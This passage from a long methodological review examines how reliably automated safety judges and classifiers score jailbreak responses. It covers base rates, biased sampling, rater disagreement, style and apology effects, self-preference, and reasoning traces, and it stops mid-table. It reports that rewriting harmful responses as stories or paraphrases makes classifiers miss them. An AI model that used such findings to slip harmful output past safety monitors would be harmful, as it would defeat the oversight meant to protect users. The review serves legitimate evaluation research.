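These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the scorers, because the samples differ in difficulty, in the share of harmful responses and in what raters were asked to judge. Even within one study, the overall figure may not apply to a particular kind of harm. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with clinical consensus on responses to users showing signs of psychosis. Overall kappas were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, but on individual criteria they ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

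### One set of responses, four success rates

Gao's comparison shows most clearly how a poor scorer affects a benchmark result, because every scorer graded the same responses. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, comes with its own safety classifier and 596 responses for validating it. Three people labelled each response, and Gao took the majority label as correct. Gao compared the classifier with three small open models from Microsoft and Alibaba, each given a short prompt to judge whether the response complied with the harmful request.

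The reported recall and the number of correct detections imply that people called about 270 of the responses harmful. Combining this with the precision gives the attack success rate that each scorer would have reported.

| Scorer | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Implied attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 0.901 | 53% |
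| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.621 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.571 | 3% |

A paper using the smallest judge would have described these models as nearly immune to attack. The judge's precision of 0.889 is not reassuring, because it flagged only about 18 responses. Its accuracy was 57%, barely better than the 55% a scorer would get by labeling every response harmless.

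The classifier's errors are much smaller and in the opposite direction. It flagged about 16% of the harmless responses, which raised the success rate by 8 points. The comparison favored the classifier, because HarmBench's developers assembled these responses to validate it. The judges were at a disadvantage, because Gao did not tune their prompts and the largest has about 7 billion parameters. The comparison is strong evidence against using a small model with an untested prompt, but it gives little reason to expect the same recall from the far more capable judges in the other studies.

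### How the share of harmful responses changes the figures

Precision and kappa depend on the share of harmful responses as well as on the scorer. The table shows how much they change with that share for a judge with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.04.

| Share harmful | Accuracy | Kappa | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.99 |

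The judge is equally good in every row. Accuracy is highest when harm is rare, because most responses are then easy to get right. Kappa peaks near an even split, and precision rises with the share of harmful responses. A developer who validates this judge on a balanced sample will measure a precision of 0.95. If the developer then uses it on a well-trained model that gives harmful responses 5% of the time, about half the responses it flags as harmful will be harmless.

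*MHSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour by AI counsellors, contains a real example of this effect. Its judge agreed with one expert on 86.8% of responses, with a kappa of 0.327, and with a second expert on only 80.0%, but with a higher kappa of 0.387. In the only plausible set of counts that fits the published precision and recall, the first expert called 82 of 91 responses harmful and the second called 67 of 90 harmful. Against the first expert, the judge flagged 75 of the 82 harmful responses, a recall of 91.5%, but it also flagged 5 of the 9 harmless ones. The high recall does not show that the judge can tell harmful responses from harmless ones, and nine harmless responses are too few to test this well.

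Studies should report the true positive rate and false positive rate separately, along with the share of harmful responses in the sample. Both rates stay the same when only that share changes, but they change when the responses become harder to judge.

### A Coin Flip for Safety

*A Coin Flip for Safety* argues that researchers validate scorers on fairly ordinary text and then use them on responses to attacks, which are harder to score because they may be garbled, evasive or written in the style of an unfamiliar model. High agreement with human raters in validation may therefore be weak evidence of agreement on the benchmark.

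The researchers gave 100 of the 400 requests in HarmBench's test set to four open models (Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B). They tested five conditions, which were direct requests and four published attack methods. People graded the responses on a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) through 3 (partial compliance with significant caveats) to 5 (full compliance). Grades of 3 or higher counted as harmful.

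The researchers graded 2,370 responses themselves and hired labellers for another 4,272. The labellers first had to pass a quiz of ten examples. The researchers reviewed 90 of the labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels.

They then tested four scorers built for safety work: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. For the main comparison they selected 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every pairing of model and attack, so that guessing would be right half the time. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama's responses to direct requests and 58% of the larger Gemma's. Average accuracy across all four scorers was 57% according to the text but 53% according to a figure caption.

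Moving the cut-off did not improve agreement with the human raters. Depending on the attack on Llama, the probability that JailJudge gives a harmful response a higher score than a harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The scorers' average grades were not clearly related to the human grades either.

A natural response to unreliable scorers is to use several and trust them when they agree. To test this, the researchers defined a concordance score for each response. If *p* is the share of scorers that call it harmful, the score is

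1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With four scorers, agreement is 1 for a unanimous verdict, 0.19 for a three-to-one split, and 0 for an even split. On several of the 100 requests, average agreement was close to 1 even though the scorers consistently contradicted the human labels. Their mistakes also overlapped. One scorer's accuracy fell from 59% to 30% on responses that the other three all got wrong. If the mistakes had been unrelated, it would have stayed at 59%.

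These errors matter most for attacks that try many times. One of the attack methods drew up to 10,000 responses per request, and under the any-success rule a single false alarm counts as a success. A scorer with an FPR of 4% and independent errors would flag at least one of 100 harmless responses 98% of the time. When the researchers scaled the success rates by the scorer's precision, the many-tries attack fell from most successful to least successful in one comparison. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request before declaring a success. This helps less if the same request keeps producing the same false alarm.

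### Testing the coin-flip result

The paper's abstract gives 6,642 human labels and its introduction 6,442, but the two batches of labels add up to 6,642. A more serious error is that the paper counts 1,437 responses as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but gives the percentages as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, the reverse of what the counts imply. The counts are almost certainly right, because the paper also reports that the number of responses falls steadily from grade 1 to grade 5, so the three harmful grades could hold at most 60% of the responses.

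The sampling raises a larger problem. Before any labelling, the researchers ran a fifth scorer, a version of StrongREJECT, and kept only the responses it flagged as harmful. They did this because most attack attempts fail, and paying people to read thousands of plain refusals would have taught them little. But the filter removes plain refusals, which scorers get right and which are common in benchmarks.

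Suppose 500 of 10,000 responses are harmful, and two scorers each have a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.04, so each is right about 95% of the time. The first flags 780 responses, 400 harmful and 380 harmless, and people label only those. How well the second scorer does on these 780 depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

| Overlap in the scorers' mistakes | Second scorer's accuracy on the 780 | Its accuracy on all 10,000 |
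|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 88% | 95% |
| Half of the 380 false alarms fool it too | 71% | 95% |
| Four fifths of them fool it too | 56% | 95% |

(The last two rows assume that it catches 360 of the 400 harmful responses.) A scorer that is right 95% of the time on a benchmark can therefore appear no better than chance on responses chosen in this way. The selection probably explains much of the gap between the HarmBench classifier's accuracy here and the 90% that Gao measured, though the attacks, the models and the human rubric also differ. This sample does not establish the headline claim that scorers perform near chance in adversarial evaluations. It also cannot show how much harm scorers miss, because it excludes every harmful response that StrongREJECT rated safe.

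Two findings hold despite the selection. The first is StrongREJECT's precision on the labelled responses, which the selection cannot distort because precision concerns only flagged responses. People judged just 22% of the flagged responses to be harmful. That figure reflects an unusual mix of attacks, some with thousands of attempts, so it would not carry over to an ordinary benchmark, but it shows that a large share of reported successes can be false. The second finding is the overlap between the scorers' errors. As the table's first row shows, selection alone would have left the other scorers with respectable accuracy. They could do as badly as they did only if they also misclassified many of the responses that StrongREJECT misclassified, or if the attacks had made them worse in general. In the first case, a panel of scorers gives much less protection than its size suggests.

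The design would have been better if people had also labeled a small random sample of the unflagged responses, with each of those labels given more weight in the calculation. Even a few hundred of these labels would have allowed an estimate of accuracy across the whole benchmark.

### Whether human labels are a sound standard

All these studies treat human labels as correct, but the raters disagree with each other. In the studies that report inter-rater kappa, it ranges from 0.67 to 0.76. In *MHSafeEval*, two experts rated nearly the same responses, and one called 90% of them harmful while the other called 74% harmful. A gap of that size between two models would count as a large difference in safety.

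Disagreement between raters limits how closely even a perfect scorer can match them. It also makes comparisons between judges and people misleading when the judge is held to an easier standard. In *Intent Laundering*, the judge agreed with the majority label of three experts on 90% of responses for safety, while pairs of experts agreed on 82%. The paper concludes that the judge surpasses human agreement. But a majority label is less noisy than a single expert's label, so it is easier to match. If each expert is right 90% of the time and makes independent mistakes, two experts agree on 82% of responses, and the majority of three is right on 97%. A judge as accurate as one expert would then match the majority on 88%, close to the observed 90%. The judge did look better than a single expert at rating whether responses were of practical use, where it matched the majority on 94% of responses and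 pairs of experts agreed on 77%.

Raters disagree partly through carelessness, which more raters can average out, and partly because they have different views of what is harmful, in which case a majority vote hides the minority's view. Aroyo and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES Dataset* to preserve these differences of opinion. It has many ratings for each conversation and records each rater's age, gender and ethnicity, so users can study how opinions vary within and between groups. Most scorer validations have only two or three raters per response, too few to tell a careless rater from one with a different standard. The raters are also often chosen for convenience. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri used employees of their company, and Mondal and colleagues used staff at their institution.

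Raters also answer different questions in different studies. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, they judged whether the model intended to comply, so confident instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. *Intent Laundering* separates safety from practicality, so a response can be unsafe but useless. A scorer trained to detect usable harm will disagree with raters who judge willingness, even if neither makes a mistake. The raters behind the 22% figure did not require the content to work, so a stricter standard of usable harm would probably have produced an even lower figure.

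The cut-off between safe and unsafe matters as much as the question scorers are asked. *Intent Laundering* counts a response rated "moderately unsafe" as safe, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful. *IndicSafe* told annotators to choose "unsafe" if a response felt 60/40 unsafe. Its judge's instructions also class factual errors as unsafe, so a wrong answer about a state capital could lower a model's safety score.

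Human raters and automated judges usually work from the same rubric, so high agreement shows that the judge applies the rubric much as people do. Agreement cannot establish whether the rubric describes harm well, which requires examining definitions and prompts as Chouldechova and colleagues did.

### Consistency between scorers without human labels

Many evaluations have no human labels, so researchers compare scorers with each other. Agreement between scorers varies about as widely as their agreement with people. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that answer from retrieved documents, three safety classifiers had pairwise kappas of 0.47, 0.48 and 0.66. One of them, ShieldGemma, flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime than the others but more about weapons, which suggests that the classifiers follow different policies. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026),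 seven scorers had an overall kappa of 0.23, with pairs ranging from 0.03 to 0.67. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, the attack success rates from two recent safety classifiers differed by about 30% for each of two models.

*Do Encoders Suffice?* handles disagreement among its seven scorers by keeping only responses that either none of them or at least five rated harmful. This produces cleaner labels for training and testing, but it discards the borderline responses, where scorers most need checking. It also keeps any response that all seven scorers got wrong.

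Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, examined what judges disagree about. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 300 prompts that sought advice or automated decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and 56 about violence, crime and similar subjects. Six judges assessed each answer on six criteria, including whether it was safe and whether it was a refusal. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa for any number of raters and falls below 0 when agreement is worse than chance.

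| Question to the judges (English answers) | Regulated advice: alpha | Regulated advice: raw agreement | Violence: alpha | Violence: raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | −0.04 | 74% | 0.60 | 92% |
| Is the response a refusal? | 0.40 | 99.8% | 0.90 | 95% |

On regulated advice, the judges agreed about safety 74% of the time, which was no better than chance. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while most of the others labeled nearly everything safe. In an extreme version of this pattern, where five judges label every answer safe and a sixth labels every answer unsafe, two thirds of all pairs of labels agree, but alpha is about −0.2 because the judges never agree on which answers are unsafe. The judges disagreed about the definition of safety, in this case whether a model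 may estimate someone's credit score at all.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also checked whether each judge gave the same labels after they translated the answers into five other languages. GPT-4o-mini, which was grading its own answers, gave the regulated-advice answers the same safety label 100% of the time, but alpha was undefined because it had labeled every one of them safe.

Judges that disagree about individual responses may still rank models in nearly the same order. In *EUDAIMONIA*, changing the judge from Claude to GPT-5.4 or Gemini barely altered the ranking of 26 models (rank correlations of at least 0.96), even though GPT-5.4 had a kappa of only 0.44 with human annotators in the larger study. The models' violation rates ranged from 13.8% to 67.3%, so moderate errors rarely changed the order. Al Hasan and Biswas's two judges agreed only weakly on harmful compliance, where several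 models had rates around 1% or less. A noisy judge can separate models whose violation rates differ widely, but not the well-trained models that developers most often want to compare.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, propose testing a judge's consistency before comparing it with people at all. They change the judge's prompt in trivial ways, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms, and have it grade the same material under each version. They then fit a model from educational testing, in which the probability of a grade of at least *k* is

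P(grade ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the underlying quality of the item, βₖ is the threshold for grade *k*, and α is how sharply the grades respond to quality. Each version of the prompt has its own α and βₖ, but θ is the same across versions, so the model can separate the effect of the wording from differences in quality.

Choi and colleagues compare a judge's quality estimates with those from human grades only if the judge first meets two conditions. The spread of estimated quality among items with the same grade must vary by less than 10% between versions of the prompt, and at least 70% of the variance in the estimates must reflect real differences between items rather than uncertainty. They tested seven judges on the quality of text and images, so their method could be applied to safety benchmarks, but they report no results for them. The two conditions could identify a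 judge whose harmlessness grades depend on a typing error in the rubric. A judge that consistently grades the politeness of a response instead of its content would meet both conditions, and the problem would appear only in the comparison with human raters.

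## What happens when only the style of a response changes

A scorer can match human ratings for the wrong reason. If most of the safe responses in a validation set begin with an apology, a scorer that detects only apologies will match the ratings most of the time. Researchers can expose this by changing the wording of a response, keeping its content, and scoring both versions. If people give both versions the same label but the scorer does not, the difference in its scores is construct-irrelevant variance.

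Rewriting a response to change its style can also remove or soften its content, so people have to label the new versions. Some judges change their verdict when they grade identical text twice, so a style effect counts only if it is larger than that variation. The largest published style effects come from judges choosing the safer of two responses, and may not carry over to most benchmarks, which grade one response at a time.

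### Lists, news reports and stories

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested four safety classifiers on 100 responses from JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak benchmark. A majority of three human raters had labelled half of the responses harmful. A language model rewrote each response as a bulleted list, a news report and a story, with instructions to keep all the information. People then labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the originals for every list and story and for 99% of the news reports.

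The story versions changed the classifiers' errors most. The last column gives the ASR based on each classifier's labels for these 100 responses, compared with 50% based on the human labels.

| Classifier | Harmful responses missed, original → story | Harmless responses flagged, original → story | Implied ASR, original → story |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 55% → 39% |
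| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 30% → 17% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 55% → 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 54% → 58% |

Rewriting responses as stories made three classifiers more lenient and Llama Guard slightly stricter. A news style doubled the HarmBench classifier's miss rate to 24% but barely affected the others, and a list format made all four slightly more accurate.

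Each error rate is based on only 50 responses. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more harmful responses in story form than in their original form, which is unlikely to be chance, but Llama Guard's shift was only three more false alarms and one fewer miss. Human labelers also marked each response only as harmful or harmless. A story can hide instructions among description and make them harder to use without becoming harmless, so some of the leniency may reflect a real loss of detail. Text written deliberately to mislead a scorer caused much larger errors than these ordinary changes of style.

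### Choosing the safer of two responses

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 judges which of two responses was safer, with ties allowed. One test paired each response with a copy that differed only in opening with an apology, so the researchers treated a tie as the correct answer. Each judge's score was the percentage of pairs in which it chose the apologetic copy minus the percentage in which it chose the original. GPT-4 Turbo scored 97 percentage points, GPT-4o 83 and Claude 3 Haiku 67. Cohere's Command R favored the original, scoring −49, and the larger Command R Plus was almost neutral at −2.

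These figures measure how consistently a judge prefers the apology, but not how strongly, because even a slight preference can decide every pair when the responses are otherwise identical. In a second test, closer to real use, the researchers paired responses from two different models, added the apology to all of one model's responses, and measured the change in that model's win rate. It rose by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 13 with GPT-4o and 10 with Claude 3 Haiku. It fell by 8 with Command R and changed by only 1 with Command R Plus or Mistral Large.

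Rewording responses to make them longer changed win rates by at most 2 points. However, the judges' instructions included a worked example in which a longer rewording of the same answer counted as a tie, and no example covered apologies. This may explain part of the difference between the effects of length and apologies. The result is also weak evidence about reward models or responses with long reasoning. Swapping the order of the two responses had a larger effect than any change of style, up to 29 points, but this problem does not arise when a judge grades one response at a time.

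Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also compared the judges with human annotators on the original pairs.

| Type of harm | Pairs | Agreement with humans, 11 judges | Agreement, panel of larger judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 1,152 | 66–78% | 77% |
| Toxicity | 428 | 64–70% | 71% |
| Sexually explicit content | 484 | 47–73% | 63% |
| Misinformation | 131 | 50–61% | 63% |
| Self-harm | 108 | 47–59% | 60% |
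| All | 2,303 | 62–71% | 71% |

How often a judge agreed with humans was a poor predictor of how much style influenced it. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement of any single judge (71%) but also a 66-point preference for apologies. Command R Plus, which tied for the lowest agreement (62%), had almost no preference for them.

A majority vote among several judges matched or came close to the best single judge on agreement. It helped less with style, because voting cancels biases only when they point in different directions, and nine of the 11 judges favoured the apology. The most resistant panel had three judges, chosen partly because their biases opposed each other, but apologies and response order still affected its verdicts. The researchers chose these judges using results from the same tests, so the panel's advantage may be smaller on new data.

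### Newer judges

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test of single-response scoring in *Style Over Substance*. They added fixed sentences before or after 600 responses, half harmful and half refusals, without changing the original text, and counted how many of each scorer's correct verdicts became wrong. Sentences that only set a tone, such as disclaimers, reversed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, and at most 0.6% for any other language model they tested. Sentences that also made a claim, such as an opening refusal, had larger effects.

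| Scorer | Largest share of correct "harmful" verdicts reversed | Verdicts that changed on identical text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only instructions | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 1.5% |

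For most of these scorers, the effects are close to the noise. Some additions helped. Adding a disclaimer led Claude to catch ten harmful responses it had previously missed, and it missed no new ones. Two annotators checked 100 of the reversed verdicts and confirmed 90 as scorer errors; in the other ten, the benchmark's label was wrong. Only one annotator was independent of the paper, and that person reviewed 40 of the 145 items in the full check.

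The two studies are only loosely comparable, so they don't establish that style effects have shrunk since 2025. Adding a sentence is a milder change than rewriting a whole response, and Zhou and colleagues tested small and mid-sized judges rather than the strongest ones. Newer versions of a classifier also aren't always less sensitive to style. Llama Guard 3 was the least affected classifier when Eiras and colleagues turned responses into stories, but Llama Guard 4 was among the most affected in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

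Vishnubhotla and colleagues rewrote whole responses, producing ten versions of each of 300 regulated-advice answers. Four of their six judges gave two versions of the same answer the same safety label about 98% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 85% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 78%. The four more consistent judges labeled almost everything safe, so their labels had little room to vary. Nobody checked that the versions were equivalent, and some rewrites made an endorsement firmer or more hedged, which changes the advice itself in a hiring decision.

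The most worrying results are for safety classifiers. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a small language model paraphrase responses and scored the results with six classifiers. At least one paraphrase reversed the verdict for under 1% of the responses that a classifier had confidently rated safe, but for 36% to 75% of those confidently rated unsafe. The measure exaggerates the problem because a single reversal among many paraphrases counts, and because the small model that wrote the paraphrases also judged whether they kept their meaning.

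Pinneri and Louizos then retrained the classifiers to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores. Average reversal rates fell for all six classifiers, including from 45% to 25% for the larger Llama Guard 3. The improvement extended only partly to styles not used in training, such as legalese and pirate talk. On those styles, the retrained Llama Guard reversed 10.0% of its confident safe verdicts, up from 6.5% before retraining.

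Changing a judge's instructions can make it less sensitive to style. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and grade only usable harmful content, its rate of reversed verdicts fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. But the wording of the instructions can also affect the scores. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that prompts describing the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" produced consistently higher rates of harmful verdicts than equivalent prompts worded differently.

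### Judges and their own model family

Models from one developer often write alike, so a judge might favour responses from its own family. This is hard to measure because those responses may also be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) held the responses fixed and compared judges. In pairwise comparisons of quality, answers from Qwen models received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from judges in three other families, a difference of 7.6 points. This difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for other families would have given a difference of 16 points, much of it due to the quality of Qwen's answers.

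Familiar style may partly explain the effect. Text from a judge's own model family was more predictable to that judge, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not treat this correlation as proof of the mechanism.

Other results on quality are mixed:

- *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges scored their own families higher after an adjustment for quality.
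- In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own family's medical answers 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than other judges did. That average includes answers from the judge itself.
- Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found much stronger self-preference in pairwise choices than in single-response grading. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, it shifted scores by up to 10 points, though several judges showed none. A panel reduced the bias without removing it.
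- *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no self-preference when newer GPT and Claude judges worked from a detailed rubric.

There is less evidence on safety scoring itself. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found no systematic difference between GPT-5-mini's and a Claude judge's ratings of GPT-5 answers. *MHSafeEval* also rules out self-preference, on the grounds that its GPT and Gemini judges agreed about equally often on GPT counsellors (60%) and Gemini counsellors (62%). But an agreement rate does not show which judge was more lenient, so two judges that each favoured their own family could produce the same figures. Judges may therefore still favour their own family when scoring harmlessness, though the quality studies suggest this bias would be smaller in single-response grading.

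### How style can change a ranking

A model that apologises more can score as safer than another that gives harmful responses equally often. In the pairwise test by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, an apology alone raised the win rate by 10 to 15 points with five of the 11 judges. Style can also distort single-response scores. At the HarmBench classifier's error rates in the study by Eiras and colleagues, a model that writes in the original style and is harmful 10% of the time would get a measured attack success rate of 0.88 × 0.10 + 0.22 × 0.90, or 28.6%. A model that writes stories and is harmful 20% of the time would get 0.64 × 0.20 + 0.14 × 0.80, or 24.0%. The second model is harmful twice as often but would rank as safer. Real models rarely differ this much in style, so the example shows a possible error rather than a typical one.

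Real failures do differ in style, however. In the child-safety benchmark *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) found that most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failing responses declined the request but then gave usable help, while most of those from Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2 supplied the harmful material outright. A scorer that credits an opening refusal would undercount Gemini's failures more than the others'.

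Adding the same wording to every response can change the verdicts on some models more than others. When Zhou and colleagues added the opening refusal to harmful responses, it reversed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 39% of those from Vicuna-13B and 26% from Llama 2, but only 8% from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They could not confirm that style changed the four models' ranking, because the models' scores were too close together to distinguish a style effect from sampling error.

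Scorers can also be stricter with some models than with others, for reasons nobody has isolated. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 graded the same clinical responses. GPT-5.4-nano's unsafe rate was 54 points higher than Claude Sonnet 5's when Gemini was the judge, but only 5 points higher when Grok was. The responses differed in content as well as style, so these results can't be attributed to style alone, but the choice between these two judges could easily change which model looks safer.

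### When tone is part of the harm

For some harms, tone is part of harmlessness, which is a fair objection to the fixed-content design. One *CAREBench* prompt came from a lonely child whose parents had taken away a phone. Kimi K2's reply promised that the chatbot would always be waiting and listed other devices the child could use to reach it. Much of the harm comes from the reply's intimacy, and a less intimate version that encouraged the child to talk to someone would deserve a different label.

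Changing the style of a response may also change how harmful it is, but the design can account for this if people label both versions. If their labels change along with the scorer's, the style was relevant to harmlessness. In the study by Eiras and colleagues, the human labels barely changed. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant assumed that an apology leaves safety unchanged and did not ask raters, so their study is more open to the objection that style matters. A reader might reasonably find a conspiracy theory less persuasive after an apology. This is a much weaker defence of the scorer when the response gives working instructions, which are equally usable with or without an apology.

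A developer who wants tone to count can include it in the definition of harmlessness or score it separately. Adding tone to the rubric may not be enough. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they mostly kept their own boundary between safe and unsafe when told to apply a different one. The developer would also need to test the scorer on pairs of responses that differ only in tone, including some where people think the tone should change the label.

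## Scoring responses that contain long reasoning

A reasoning model works through a request in intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its final answer. Traces are usually much longer than answers and read differently, because they contain tentative ideas, contradictions and reversals. Developers built most safety scorers for answers, so anyone testing a reasoning model must first decide which text to score.

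### The answer, the trace or both

Suppose a user asks how to silence a neighbour's smoke alarm without the neighbour noticing. In its reasoning trace, the model outlines two ways to do it, then notes that someone could die as a result. In its answer, the model declines and suggests that the fire service could check an alarm that keeps going off by mistake. A judge grading harm from 1 to 5 could reasonably give the answer a 1, because it offers no help with the request. The same judge could give the trace a 4, because anyone who sees it can read the two methods. Given both, the judge might assign a 2, since the model considered something harmful and then declined.

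Evaluators do not always make this choice deliberately. *ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that commercial models return the trace and the answer in separate fields, while open models write both as one text with a marker between them. If the testing software fails to split the text at the marker, the scorer receives both. This is a particular problem for phrase matching, because words such as "wait" and "however" are much more common in unsafe traces than in unsafe answers. If the phrase list includes "However", a long trace could easily count as a refusal whatever the model went on to do.

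*Chain of Risk* measures how often the trace and the answer differ in safety, across 15 models given 41,000 prompts each. Two judges graded the traces and answers separately on 20 principles, such as child safety and legal compliance, from 1 (no meaningful concern) to 5 (severe violation). A text counted as a severe failure if the judges' average score reached 4 on any principle. The paper calls a severe failure in the trace followed by a safer answer a "leak", and the reverse an "escape". In one escape, a user asked for recipes that might exist in a video game. The trace discussed the game's setting, but the answer gave instructions for real weapons.

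| Model | Mean grade, answers | Mean grade, traces | Leaks | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.011 | 1.033 | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 1.019 | 1.021 | 0.16% | 0.26% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 1.019 | 1.047 | 0.49% | 0.20% |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 1.039 | 1.059 | 3.05% | 0.63% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.086 | 1.091 | 1.57% | 1.69% |

All 15 models had a higher mean grade for traces than for answers. The gaps are tiny because most prompts led to no violation and most of the 20 principles don't apply to any given prompt. They are still large enough to change the models' ranking. Ranked from least to most harmful, GPT-OSS-20B is second on answers and eighth on traces, while Gemini Flash 3, one of the two judges, is ninth on answers and second on traces.

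The pattern is less uniform for severe failures. Six of the 15 models escape (fail severely only in the answer) more often than they leak (fail severely only in the trace), so scoring their traces instead of their answers would slightly lower their measured rate of severe failures.

Whether a benchmark scores the reasoning trace or the final answer also affects how well a safety method appears to work. *Chain of Risk* tests a method that shifts a model's internal activations towards patterns associated with safe responses. On about 2,000 prompts, the method cut unsafe traces from MiMo-7B-RL-Zero by 77%, from 237 to 54, but cut unsafe answers by only 24%, from 212 to 161.

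### Truncation and length

Testing software may cut a response to a fixed length before scoring it. Suppose the limit is 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a model reasons for 1,500 tokens before it answers. The scorer receives the first third of the reasoning and none of the answer. If the reasoning opens by restating the request and the answer gives full instructions, a judge may call the response harmless. If the model refuses at the end, phrase matching can score the response as harmful because the refusal comes after the cut. A model that answers in 300 tokens without reasoning would have its whole response scored, so a table comparing the two models would compare one model's answers with the beginning of the other's reasoning.

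If a model is still reasoning when it reaches its token limit, it never answers, and the evaluator must count the response as safe, count it as a failure or drop it. *Chain of Risk* allowed 2,048 tokens in its experiments on activations, while *TRACE*, a benchmark for testing safety classifiers (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), allowed 6,000. Wu and colleagues ran 1,993 prompts through four models, which should have produced 7,972 responses, but kept only 5,000 after removing those that lacked a reasoning trace or an answer. The token limit may explain some of these removals, in which case the benchmark is missing some of the longest reasoning.

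HarmBench found in 2024, before reasoning models, that measured attack success depends on output length. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the limits on how much the model may write and how much the scorer reads.

A scorer that reads everything can still lose harmful text in a long trace. Li and colleagues tested this with 200 traces and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

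F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 50.7% when it classified each trace whole. When the researchers cut the traces into 100-token windows and called a trace unsafe if the classifier flagged any window, F1 rose to 76.7% for Llama Guard 4 and from 63.9% to 85.3% for WildGuard. Both classifiers could apparently detect much of the harmful text in isolation. In a separate test on traces stretched to about 10,000 tokens, Llama Guard 4 labelled only 49.5% correctly.

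Scoring in windows makes false alarms more likely on longer texts. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless windows and its errors are independent. A harmless answer of 200 tokens then has a 4% chance of a false alarm, and a harmless trace of 1,500 tokens has a 26% chance. Models that reason at greater length would look less safe for that reason alone.

Length does not explain all the missed harm. Claude Sonnet 3.7's traces in the same paper had a median length of only 182 tokens. Among those of up to 128 tokens, existing tools caught 4% to 36% of the unsafe ones. Li and colleagues read these traces and found that Claude often included material open to misuse and presented it as medical or workplace-safety education.

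### How accurately safety classifiers label traces

To compare answers with traces directly, Li and colleagues collected 800 of each from four commercial models. Three experts labelled them, and about half were unsafe. The researchers report results for six existing moderation tools on three of the models. Every tool had a lower F1 on traces than on answers, by 0.2 to 35.2 points.

Wu and colleagues tested 18 safety classifiers on 5,000 examples in English and Chinese, each with a prompt, a reasoning trace and an answer. The responses came from Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and a copy of each with its refusals suppressed, which ensured a supply of harmful text. Fourteen classifiers did best on prompts, less well on answers and worst on traces. The other four did slightly better on traces than on answers.

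| Study | Source of the text | Classifier | F1, answers | F1, traces |
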